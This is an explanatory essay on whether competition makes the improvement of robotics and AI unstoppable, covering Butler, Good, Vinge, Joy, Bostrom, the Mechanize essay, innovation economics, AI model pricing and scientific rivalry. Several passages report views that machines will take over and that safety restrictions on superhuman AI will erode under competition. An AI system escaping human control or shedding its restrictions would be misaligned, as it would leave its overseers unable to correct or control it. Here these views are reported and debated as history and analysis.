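# Does the pressure to improve machines ever stop? Markets, research and the course of robotics and AI

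## What does the claim say, and who has made it?

Engineers in robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) build machines to do work that used to need a person, mostly physical work in robotics and work with information in AI. Despite pauses and disappointments, later machines in both fields have done more than earlier ones and needed less supervision. A long line of writers, beginning with a sheep farmer in colonial New Zealand, has argued that competition drives this improvement and that no decision to stop it will hold for long. Firms compete for customers, scientists for discoveries, and states for military advantage. Because a better machine helps in each contest, these writers argue, someone always has a reason to build one.

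In this argument, a machine's capability is which tasks it can complete and how reliably it completes them. Its autonomy is how much it does without a person directing or supervising it. The two often grow together, but a machine can have one without much of the other. A pocket calculator is very capable at arithmetic but has almost no autonomy. The float valve in a cistern can do only one thing, yet it works unattended for years.

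### The argument step by step

1. At any level of capability, somebody gains by going further.
2. Those who abstain lose ground to those who do not.
3. So no limit that people set themselves will last, and only nature or cost can end the process.
4. So machines become steadily more capable and more autonomous.

Let *b* be what a party would gain by going beyond some level of capability, before expenses, and *k* what the move would cost that party. Development could stop at that level for three reasons. First, *k* may exceed *b* for everyone, though *b* is still positive for some. This is a limit of cost, or of nature if no amount of money would be enough. Second, *b* may have fallen to zero for everyone able to continue, so nobody has a use for anything better. This makes the level a stopping point. Third, a company, profession or state may choose not to proceed even though *b* exceeds *k*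 for it. This is a self-imposed limit. Anyone who makes the claim accepts that cost and nature can stop development, denies that there are stopping points, and expects self-imposed limits to give way.

Because step 1 applies to "any" level, a single level at which customers, researchers and generals were all content would refute it. But the "somebody" need not be the same party each time. A manufacturer may be satisfied with a machine that sells, and a university laboratory or an army may then continue to improve it.

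Step 2 introduces rivalry, which raises *b* because going further now brings the benefit of the better machine and also spares its owner the loss of falling behind. Step 3 then follows only if nobody can bind all the rivals at once, an assumption the argument's supporters often leave unstated. If a law or treaty covered everyone able to go further, and they obeyed it, none of them would fall behind by abstaining. The word "steadily" in step 4 does not follow, because constant pressure could still produce uneven progress. Greater autonomy follows only if rivals gain by taking people out of the work.

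Two older ideas lie close to this argument. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. A determinist about railways would hold that the steam engine and the iron rail led to the railway more or less by themselves, and that the railway then remade towns, working hours and wars. The technological imperative is narrower: whatever people become able to do, they will do. (Some writers give it a moral turn, so that what we can do we ought to do, and others a practical one, in which a large technical system leaves its operators no choice but to extend it.)

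People who argue from competition share the determinist's doubt that anyone is steering technology, but they explain the lack of control by people's choices. Each person decides for ordinary reasons, and control is missing only because no one decides for everyone. Competition also offers a reason why what can be built would get built, which the technological imperative merely asserts. As a general law, that slogan is false, since inventors have patented many workable devices that nobody went on to make.

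### Three readings that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that progress in machines cannot stop may mean that people will always feel pressure to improve them, that the machines will always become more capable, or that the course of history is fixed.

Endless pressure to improve machines does not guarantee that they will improve endlessly. Machines could also keep improving without competition, since a single company with no rivals, or a single world government, might go on improving them out of curiosity or habit. Neither the pressure nor the growing capability determines what gets built. Firms that never stop competing could work on better hearing aids or better missiles, and on tools for workers or machines that replace them.

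Someone who believes the outcome is fixed is claiming much more about direction than someone who believes only that the pressure to improve machines is permanent. They may be claiming less about duration, because a fixed course can have an end. The two claims therefore need different evidence. A chart of machines doing better every year is evidence of a rise over the years it covers, but it is weak evidence about whether the pressure behind that rise is permanent and hardly any evidence about whether another path was open.

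### Butler's machines

The sheep farmer was Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist. *Darwin Among the Machines*, his letter of 13 June 1863 to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*, applied Darwin's theory of evolution, published less than four years earlier, to engineering. Natural selection keeps the variations that help animals survive, and Butler proposed that people select machines in the same way, keeping and copying the useful ones and letting the rest die out. His example was the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe. It had once been a broad, flat foot that kept the hot bowl off the table, and it had shrunk as smokers stopped needing it. He thought human selection was quicker than natural selection, but less sure.

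Butler's letter rests this mechanism entirely on human interest in better appliances. It does not require machines to want anything, or yet require people to compete with one another. He saw autonomy as part of the result, since people were daily giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would be to them what intellect had been to humanity. He thought it was "simply a question of time" before machines held supremacy. He then demanded the destruction of every machine, and added that if readers thought this impossible, their servitude had already begun. It is hard to judge how seriously he meant any of this, as the letter is at least half a joke.

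Rivalry between people enters the argument nine years later, in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), which contains a treatise called "The Book of the Machines". Its fictional author reasons that animals progress because they struggle with one another. Machines cannot struggle, so people do it for them by encouraging the good machines and scrapping the bad. Anyone who neglects this duty is "left behind in the race of competition", suffers for it and perhaps dies. This is nearly all of step 2 of the argument. The one serious reply to the treatise within the novel treats machines as extra limbs of the human body. Its author fears instead that machines will make competition between people less severe and so let the human race degenerate, but he too thinks that the prospect of advantage keeps machines improving.

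The Erewhonians respond by limiting themselves. They destroy all the inventions of the preceding 271 years, and the ban has held for some five centuries when the narrator arrives. A satire cannot show whether real bans work, but Butler is careful about the conditions for this one. It follows a civil war that is said to have killed half the population. The enemies of machinery needed machines to win that war, so they used every known improvement in weapons, and new ones were invented during the fighting. Afterwards they had no competitors, because Butler put the country behind mountains, with no industrial neighbour to overtake it.

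### From Good's last invention to Joy's relinquishment

A century after Butler's letter, the mathematician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War, described a second way that machines could keep improving. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People do all the selecting in Butler's account, but in Good's they have to start the process, which might then continue without competition between people to drive it.

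Good also considered whether development would stop at human-level intelligence. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said it made no sense to build a machine as intelligent as a man, since people already produce human brains by an easier method. Barrat quotes Good's answer in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary intellect would be uneconomical. But if engineers could build one, he thought it fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the money, and that machine would be worth having. His reasoning is valid, because an unprofitable level of a product is not a stopping point if developers can reach a profitable level beyond it. However, his estimate that the cost would double was a guess.

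Good at first welcomed the prospect. His paper opens with the statement that human survival depends on building such a machine early. By 1998 he had changed his mind. He wrote a biographical note in the third person for a computing society's award, which Barrat later obtained from Good's former assistant. In it, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", explaining that "because of international competition, we cannot prevent the machines from taking over". He gave no further argument there. His case shows that people can believe machines are unstoppable with either hope or dread, since he held the belief first with hope and later with dread.

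The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used "Singularity" to mean the moment when technology creates intelligence greater than human and the old ways of predicting events stop working. In *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) argued that if the Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understood the threat and feared it. He reasoned that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage so compelling that "forbidding such things merely assures that someone else will get them first".

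Vinge extended this reasoning from halts in development to limits built into the machine. He argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman mind safe would also make it less able than an unrestricted one, so he expected human competition to favour the dangerous version and erode the limits.

His confidence was conditional. He wrote that if single nerve cells do far more computing than most researchers supposed, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s and the runaway might never come. The claim allows for such a natural limit. He also didn't think the outcome was fixed. He argued that people start the process and have some freedom over its initial conditions, although they may not know which choices are right. He did not explain why governments that all shared the same deadly fear could not act together, even though his argument requires a "someone else" whom none of them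 can reach.

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, was similarly alarmed but drew the opposite practical conclusion. Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, dated his unease to a 1998 meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He warned in the magazine *Wired* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things at the scale of molecules) threatened humanity's survival. A press report on the website of IATP, an American farm and trade policy institute, quotes his remedy of "relinquishment", which meant limiting development of the technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He cited as a precedent the United States' decision to stop developing biological weapons. He thought scientists would have to adopt strict codes of ethics to verify that everyone was complying.

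So Joy disputed step 3, and the replies he received defended it. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) maintained that the developments were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead of relinquishment. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a reply from the circle that had founded the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation, dismissed global relinquishment as obviously unrealistic. Joy and Kurzweil were closer than the exchange suggests, since both relied on professional ethics. But Joy wanted codes that would help to keep some knowledge out of reach, whereas Kurzweil wanted guidelines for people who were going to acquire it anyway. Whether that difference is large depends on how well such limits have held in practice, and the one precedent reported from Joy's side could not settle that.

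### Bostrom's conjecture

The most careful of these claims comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he proposed what he called the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities ...".

He compares research to pouring sand into a box. The box represents all the basic capabilities that possible technologies could provide, and the sand represents research effort. Where people pour the sand determines which corners fill first, but if they keep pouring, the whole box fills. A government can speed up one capability and neglect another, but the neglected one still arrives eventually, either by a roundabout route or because general advances in instruments and understanding have made it so easy that a tiny effort is enough. This reasoning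 holds even in a world without rivals, because knowledge from permitted research would spill over into neglected areas.

Bostrom's conjecture is weaker than the claim about endless pressure because it is conditional on development efforts continuing, and he does not assert that they will. He points out that one may accept the conjecture and still believe that these efforts will effectively cease before the box is full. One of his scenarios for the future is a very stable political system, propped up by surveillance, that opts to preserve the status quo. People who say that competition never lets up are asserting that this condition holds. Anyone who wants to get from the conjecture to ever more capable machines has to add that premise, usually by appealing to rivalry. The neuroscientist Christof Koch did so in *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* (2015), his Scientific American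 review of a later book by Bostrom. He saw no principle that would prevent an AI more intelligent than any person, and gave competition among governments and corporations as the reason their engineers "will design ever smarter machines".

Bostrom gives no dates and no order of arrival, and he notes that obtaining a capability does not mean using it in a particular way, or at all. He also names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach however long people tried. Or some important capability might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though research in general continues. This second possibility would include a permanent self-imposed limit. Bostrom conjectures that this will not happen, and he invites readers who find the idea only roughly right to look for exceptions.

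The qualifying words matter too. *Technological completion conjecture*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, paraphrases the idea as covering "all possible technological capabilities" that the laws of physics allow. On that reading, even a trivial ability that nobody ever bothered to acquire would refute it. Bostrom's wording, "important basic capabilities", excludes such cases but leaves some room to argue over what counts as important.

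### The Mechanize essay

The strongest current version of the claim goes well past Bostrom's. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and published it on the company's website on 6 October 2025. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they contend that the course of civilisation "has already been fixed", to a first approximation, by physical constraints and economic incentives. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever anyone now chooses. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop, rather than to the captain of a ship.

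This states the fixed-outcome reading outright. Vinge left people some freedom over initial conditions, and Bostrom left open the order in which capabilities arrive. Barnett and colleagues leave little room for either. However, their image of a stream does not imply endless improvement, because a stream stops descending when it reaches the valley floor.

They begin with the choice between AI agents that take over whole jobs and AI tools that assist the people who do them, which they consider a false one. They then argue that humanity discovers the "tech tree", the order in which inventions depend on earlier ones, rather than designing it. As evidence, they point out that separate inventors often arrive at the same device at about the same time, and that civilisations without contact developed similar techniques. They also review past attempts to control technology and respond to the obvious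 counterexamples of nuclear power and human cloning. The conclusion they draw from this record is narrower than their thesis. It covers only technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", and they concede that delay and regulation may be possible even for these.

Their conclusion about AI therefore rests on the next step. They place AI in this class because they think a machine could in principle perform any task, so a nation that declined to adopt AI would quickly fall far behind. From this they infer that the full automation of human work is inevitable. They then argue that it is also desirable and that people should hasten it.

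## Why would a firm keep improving a product that already works?

Suppose two firms sell the same kind of machine and split sales of 100 equally. An improvement costs *c*. If only one firm makes it, that firm takes 30 in sales from its rival, and if both make it, the split stays equal. The table shows what one firm has left after paying for any improvement.

| | The rival does not improve | The rival improves |
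|---|---|---|
| **The firm improves** | 80 − *c* | 50 − *c* |
| **The firm does not improve** | 50 | 20 |

Improving pays in either column if *c* is below 30. The firm wins 30 of new sales if the rival does not improve, and keeps 30 that it would otherwise lose if the rival does, so neither firm has to guess what the other will do. At *c* = 20 both improve and end with 30 each, although they would have had 50 each if neither had improved. A promise not to improve would not solve this, because a firm that broke it while the other kept it would have 60.

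If customers care less about the improvement, only 5 in sales moves to the firm that makes it. At *c* = 20, a firm that improves alone then ends with 35 instead of 50, and one that follows an improving rival ends with 30 instead of 45. So neither firm improves, though they are as much rivals as before.

Improvement can therefore end because its cost rises or because customers are satisfied. The sales that move between firms correspond to *b* in the first step of the argument, and the cost *c* corresponds to *k*. With 5 of sales at stake, the firms would still make an improvement that cost 4, so customers who care only a little do not create a stopping point in the strict sense. Customers create one when none of them would change supplier for a better machine, because then even a free improvement would earn nothing.

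The example assumes that total sales stay at 100, but a better machine might attract new buyers and leave both firms richer. It also assumes that the firms compete only once. If they competed every year, each might put off improving its machine for as long as the other did. Finally, the example covers a single improvement. Extending it to an endless series requires assuming that another improvement is always available and always moves more sales than it costs.

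### Monopolists, newcomers and ladders

The economist Kenneth Arrow explained in 1962 why a monopolist may be slow to improve its own product. Suppose it earns 100 a year from its old machine and would earn 130 from a better one, a gain of 30. A newcomer that could capture the same market with the better machine would gain all 130, so it would pay for research that the monopolist would not. Economists call this the replacement effect, because the monopolist's new profit partly replaces its old one. The effect fades if the monopolist expects a newcomer to succeed anyway. It then has to compare 130 with the little it would keep after losing its market, so the threat of competition may give it almost as much reason to improve the machine as actual competition would.

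Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman in 1991, and Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt in 1992, built theories of economic growth on this kind of replacement. In their "quality ladder" models, each successful research project moves a product up one rung, improving it by a fixed proportion. The firm that reaches a rung first takes the market and keeps it until another firm reaches the next one. The prospect of taking over the market draws outsiders into research, but each winner knows it will lose the market in turn, which makes winning worth less.

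Improvement never ends in these models because the economists assumed that quality has no upper limit and that buyers value each new improvement as much, in proportion, as the last. The models explain how rivals keep improving a product under those assumptions, but they aren't evidence that the assumptions hold for real products.

It is also unclear whether more competition makes firms improve their products faster. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, examined 311 British companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They counted each industry's patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. They measured competition by profit margins, with an industry scoring 1 if its firms sold at cost and less if they could charge more. Patenting peaked at a score of about 0.95, a margin of 5 per cent after the cost of capital, and fell on both sides in an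 inverted U. Their preferred coefficients imply about a third fewer patents at margins of 1 or 10 per cent than at the peak.

Aghion and colleagues argue that a firm's incentive to innovate depends on the difference between its profit after an innovation and its profit before. When rivals are level, competition mainly cuts what they earn without innovating, so they innovate to escape competition. A firm that has fallen behind already earns little, so competition mainly cuts what it would earn by catching up, and it may give up. When competition is fierce, more industries consist of a leader and discouraged followers, so patenting falls.

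Since successful patents can reduce competition, the economists also used changes that came from outside, such as the Thatcher government's privatisations and the European single market, and found a similar curve. When they used research spending instead of patents, on a much smaller sample, the curve had the same shape but was not statistically significant. Tingvall and Poldahl tested the theory on individual firms in 2006. They found an inverted U when they measured competition by market concentration, but not when they used profit margins, the original measure.

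So it would be rash to assume that more competition always brings more improvement. The study is less useful for judging whether improvement ever stops, because the economists fitted an exponential curve, which never reaches zero whatever the data. Patents are also a loose measure of capability, because a firm can patent a cheaper hinge that doesn't make its machine any more capable.

### Customers who have had enough

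Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School made the main economic objection, that firms improve products past the point where customers care. He studied companies that make hard disk drives. In the first chapter of *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), he recalls a friend advising him that these companies were the closest thing in business to fruit flies, which are convenient for geneticists to study because they live such short lives.

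In *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry*, Christensen (1993) compared the trend in demand for disk capacity with the trend in supply. He measured demand by the capacity that came with the median-priced computer of each class in each year, and supply by the average capacity of new drives of each size. In a later chapter of the book, *Performance Provided, Market Demand, and the Product Life Cycle*, he concludes that in each industry he explored, engineers had improved products faster than the market needed or could absorb. This is overshoot, which means improving a product beyond what its customers can use or will pay for.

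Overshoot let worse products find buyers. In 1980 Seagate, then a new company, released a 5.25-inch drive. According to Shortform's summary of the book, the drive held a sixth as much data as an 8-inch drive and took five times as long to access it. Makers of minicomputers, the mid-sized business machines of the time, had no use for it, but desktop computer makers bought it because it was small and cheap. The newer designs then improved quickly until their makers could take the older markets too.

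Christensen's demand trend is an imperfect measure of how much storage people wanted, because the disk in a mid-priced computer also reflects what disks cost. Overshoot is also an odd objection to endless improvement, since a firm overshoots only if it keeps improving a product after most of its customers are content. Christensen thought managers did this, even though contented customers had stopped rewarding improvement, to win the most demanding customers, sales to whom earned higher margins.

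In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015), an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh checked how often overshoot had happened. They consulted at least one expert on each of 77 cases from two of Christensen's books. They asked whether products had been improving faster than most customers could absorb, and did not mention disruption until the end. The experts thought there had been no overshoot in 60 cases (78 per cent). The full theory also requires that the established firms had been improving, that they could have responded to the newcomer and that they then floundered. Only seven cases (9 per cent) met every condition.

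The theory's proponents had chosen these examples themselves, and when experts disagreed about a case, King and Baatartogtokh counted the condition as met. Both facts should have favoured Christensen. However, the experts' answers are opinions, sometimes about events long past.

The 60 cases don't show that customers always want more, either. In 24 of the 77, the experts doubted that the established firms had been improving in any meaningful way, so those firms had little chance to overshoot. Excluding those cases, overshoot occurred in at most 17 of 53, or about a third. One of the 24 concerned local American slaughterers, who had used the same tools and methods for decades before the big meatpackers displaced them in the 1880s. They presumably had competitors all that time, so their case is harder than overshoot to reconcile with the view that rivalry is enough to keep improvement going.

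In other cases, people's needs grew with the product. As local computer networks became faster, customers found uses for the extra speed. Apple used the processing power of its first Macintosh for a graphical display that made the machine easier for beginners. An expert on surgery questioned whether surgery could overshoot patients' needs, since patients would always want a lower risk of death. That is a fair point, though improvement on this measure would end if the risk reached zero.

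Christensen's own account contains a reply to his objection. According to SuperSummary, another publisher of book summaries, he held that once disk buyers had enough capacity, they began to choose by physical size and later by reliability. In his general sequence, buyers choose first by functionality, then by reliability, convenience and finally price. So when customers are satisfied with a product in one respect, firms start competing on another.

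However, firms cannot assume that the next round of competition will come. Christensen and Joseph Bower expected makers of 1.8-inch drives to displace companies that stayed with 2.5-inch ones. King and Baatartogtokh point out that by 2015 nobody made 1.8-inch drives and the larger sizes dominated. Evidently, buyers could also reach a point where they did not need smaller drives.

The reply is also a better argument for endless competition than for endless growth in capability. A more reliable machine is more capable, but a smaller or cheaper one may do nothing new. It can still lead to greater capability indirectly, as the 5.25-inch drive did when it attracted new buyers and manufacturers then improved it.

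### Do buyers still pay for more capable AI?

Companies that sell access to large language models charge by the token, a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, gives list prices collected around the July 2026 launch of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Because some models use far more tokens than others on the same job, Taboga also gives the cost of running each model through the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a set of tests.

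| Model | Input, $ per million tokens | Output, $ per million tokens | Cost of the full tests, $ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 10.00 | 50.00 | 5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.00 | 30.00 | 3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.00 | 15.00 | 2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.40 | 4.40 | 712 |
| Grok 4.5 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 640 |

Claude Fable 5 cost about eight times as much to test as GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Yet GLM-5.2 had scored only about five points below the best closed model, at a time when the leaders were scoring in the high fifties. A list price is what a seller hopes to get for those last few points, so we also need to know what buyers chose.

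In 2025 many customers paid for expensive AI models even though much cheaper ones scored as well. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used records from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach many companies' models. Open models cost 90 per cent less than closed ones with the same measured intelligence. Yet open models' share of tokens stayed below 30 per cent, according to a passage from the paper quoted in whoisnnamdi's newsletter post *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. *State of AI* (2026), another analysis of OpenRouter's traffic, also found heavy use of expensive models, although hobbyists chose cheap ones.

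As prices fell, buyers also moved to better models instead of keeping the same quality and saving the money. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, in the 2026 journal version of the same research, estimate that the price of a given level of intelligence fell roughly a thousandfold. According to an extract in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. The average price per token that users paid stayed fairly flat, according to an abstract of a talk on the research posted by Bay Area Science. Some buyers may have upgraded without deciding to, if sellers replaced old models with better ones at the old price. But the upgrading looks much more like the behaviour of the customers who move 30 of sales than of the ones who move 5.

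The evidence for 2026 is less clear. Taboga reports that use of open-weight and Chinese models rose sharply in the eighteen months after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model close to the best of its day. Use of closed models also kept growing, so the cheap models did not simply take work from the expensive ones. A large share of use also does not guarantee a large share of income. If open models handled three quarters of all tokens at a tenth of the price, closed models would still bring in about three quarters of the revenue.

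Cheaper models that are nearly as good seem to have won a good deal of new work, though perhaps much less of the revenue. Pricing theory would predict roughly this. The Toulouse School of Economics paper *How should AI be priced?* describes a theoretical model in which people who gain little from AI take the cheap open version and those who gain a lot stay with the premium one. For some jobs, paying more brings no benefit. *Switchcraft* (2026), which presents a system that picks a model for each request, tested models on calling other software and found that always using the newest or most expensive one could lower accuracy as well as waste money.

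Spending on AI is still growing. The Atlanta Fed (2026), a regional branch of the American central bank, found that firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. That money covers both cheap and expensive systems, so the total is imperfect evidence that customers want capability. The income of a company with a leading model is imperfect evidence too, because, according to Taboga, customers also stay for other reasons, including bundled products, the difficulty of switching, and trust.

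Taboga finds a hint of this in share prices. In the days around Kimi K3's launch, the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax, which had few such advantages, lost 35 per cent and 17 per cent of their value respectively. Futures tied to Anthropic fell by only 2 per cent, and those tied to OpenAI by 5 per cent. He warns that war news and a wider fall in chip shares complicate the comparison, and the futures are thinly traded.

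The best evidence on whether buyers get their money's worth comes from programming. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones from a year earlier. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved batches of changes, by 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. But the number of projects rose by only 50 per cent, and the number of finished releases by 30 per cent.

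Customers responded even less. More new apps appeared in four large app marketplaces from 2025 on, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The economists cannot tell whether the extra apps are poor or people need time to find them. They also could not see most of the software that firms write for their own use. If the finding holds more widely, it resembles the two-firm example, with developers paying for better tools to compete for total use that does not grow.

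Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute the gap between code and releases to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the machine's output and the human effort that follows, so one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, finished output is (½*M*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3), where *M* is the code that machines write, *H* is human review, and both start at 1. Doubling *M* alone raises finished output by 21 per cent, and no increase in *M* alone can raise it by more than 26 per cent.

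Under those conditions, there is soon little reason to keep improving a tool that only writes code, even though customers may still want more software. A tool that could also review the code would be very valuable, so the reward for improvement moves to the next task that still needs a person. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), an article for MIT's business school, Demirer advises managers to look for where people spend too much time and see how AI can help. A firm that follows this advice will want machines that need less supervision, even if it has no use for faster coding.

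## Why would researchers keep going where no customer is asking?

There was no market for the structure of DNA in the early 1950s, but James Watson's memoir describes a race to find it, in which he and Francis Crick at Cambridge feared that Linus Pauling in California would finish first. They were competing for credit, and scientists give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever publishes it first. Credit can therefore reward further research even when sales would not. It is also hard to get enough credit, because a solved problem earns it only once and a scientist who wants more has to solve another.

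### Credit and leaderboards

In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the American sociologist Robert Merton (1963) argued that this reward leads scientists to keep their early work secret, publish too soon and quarrel over who was first, because their profession prizes originality so highly. He cited a 1947 study in which eminent American scientists named rivalry as a spur to their work more often than anything except curiosity. They may have understated its influence. Merton's rule of thumb was that a biography that calls a scientist indifferent to priority will probably describe a fight over priority a few pages later. For example, one book quotes Harvey Cushing's remark that his fellow surgeon William Halsted was indifferent to priority, and some twenty pages later prints a letter in which Halsted claims to have anticipated a rival's work on cocaine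 anaesthesia by five or six years.

Coming second is worse in science than in the two-firm market described earlier, where a firm that matched its rival's improvement kept half the sales. A scientist can, however, move to a problem nobody else is working on and may win credit there, for example by describing a new species of beetle. Competition to be first pushes researchers towards speed and novelty, but it makes machines more capable only in fields where a more capable machine counts as a discovery.

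AI researchers publish rankings based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed method of scoring, so whoever gets the highest score can claim a first at once. In 2018 researchers released GLUE, a set of nine tests of English comprehension for language models. Little more than a year later, models had passed the estimated human score, and some of the same researchers had already released a harder set, SuperGLUE. Models passed the estimated human score on that set in early 2021. In January 2025 the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, because leading models were scoring above 90 per cent on an older test. The best models at first scored below 10 per cent on the new one, but by the end of the year the top score was above 33 per cent.

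Once the best models all score close to the maximum on a benchmark, it no longer separates them, and further gains earn researchers little credit. But researchers also earn credit for writing the next benchmark, so they renew the demand for improvement themselves. A disk manufacturer, by contrast, had to hope that its customers would find a use for more capacity. High scores are imperfect evidence of capability, since the questions may have been in a model's training data. AI companies also advertise their scores, so it is hard to say how much of the effort comes from scientific competition and how much from commercial competition.

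### Public money for open-ended research

Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, made the founding case for paying scientists to do research indefinitely. In *Science, the Endless Frontier*, his July 1945 report to President Truman, he argued that new products and industries depend on basic research, which scientists do without a practical goal. Commercial pressure keeps most firms from doing much of it. He therefore wanted the government to provide steady funds and let scientists choose their own subjects, trusting in "the free play of free intellects". Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950 but gave it less independence than Bush had wanted.

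Vannevar Bush named no level of knowledge at which the public should stop paying for research. Reviewers for the National Science Foundation now consider, among other things, how far a proposal explores original or potentially transformative ideas, so a laboratory that declared its subject finished would have trouble getting another grant.

But this pressure depends on other people's money. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, after spending about $2 billion on it. Physicists still wanted it but could not pay for it themselves. European physicists found the Higgs boson, one of its main targets, with a smaller machine in 2012. Taxpayers are also customers of a sort, because Vannevar Bush had promised them better medicine, stronger defence and more jobs, though they are willing to wait longer than most customers.

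### "Technically sweet"

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, gave the best-known description of curiosity as a motive. At the 1954 hearing that cost him his security clearance, he had to explain why he had dropped his 1949 opposition to a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. He said the 1949 design had been a tortured thing that made little technical sense, but the 1951 design was so "technically sweet" that you could not argue with it. When you see something like that, he said, you go ahead, and you argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded.

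Oppenheimer's remark that scientists go ahead when they see something "technically sweet" is better evidence that an attractive solution can weaken a researcher's objections than that curiosity starts research programmes. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue in January 1950, before the "sweet" design existed. The remark is also one man's account of one change of mind, although people often quote it as a law about scientists. Oppenheimer had good reason to present his earlier opposition as technical, but the committee he chaired in 1949 had also objected to the bomb on moral grounds.

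The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the atomic bomb project in late 1944, after learning that Germany had abandoned its own. In 1985 he wrote about why his colleagues had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations would turn out right. These scientists, like Oppenheimer, put off the debate about the bomb until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few feared for their careers.

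At least one leading AI researcher has described the same pull. *The New Yorker* reported in 2015 that Bostrom had asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, why he continued research that he expected governments to misuse. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". According to the *New York Times*, he used to answer such questions by paraphrasing Oppenheimer, but had stopped by 2023, when he left Google and began to warn about AI.

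It is hard to tell how typical he was, because surveys of AI researchers have measured their worries better than their motives. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5 per cent. In a survey that Severin Field published in 2025, 78 per cent of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Those who are worried may carry on out of curiosity, because they expect the benefits to outweigh the harms, or because they think their presence makes the work safer. Each motive would respond to different things, so it matters that the evidence about them is mostly anecdotal.

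### Would somebody else have made the discovery?

Rotblat's departure did not stop the bomb. Whether one refusal changes much depends partly on how often several people are close to the same result. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and four observers found sunspots in 1611.

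Ogburn and Thomas's list of duplicate discoveries is looser than its reputation suggests. One entry pairs Archimedes with Simon Stevin, who worked on hydrostatics some eighteen centuries later. Another pairs Mendel's 1865 work on heredity with its rediscovery in 1900. More importantly, the list includes only duplicates, so it cannot show what share of discoveries are made more than once.

Merton nevertheless went further. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post on his work, quotes his 1961 hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that only one person seems to have made. He had a point, because nobody has a reason to repeat a discovery that is already widely known. The case of the chemist Henry Cavendish is something like an experiment, because he left many of his findings unpublished and other scientists later made them without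 his help. But the hypothesis is hard to refute, since its defenders can say of any discovery made only once that someone else would have made it if it hadn't been published.

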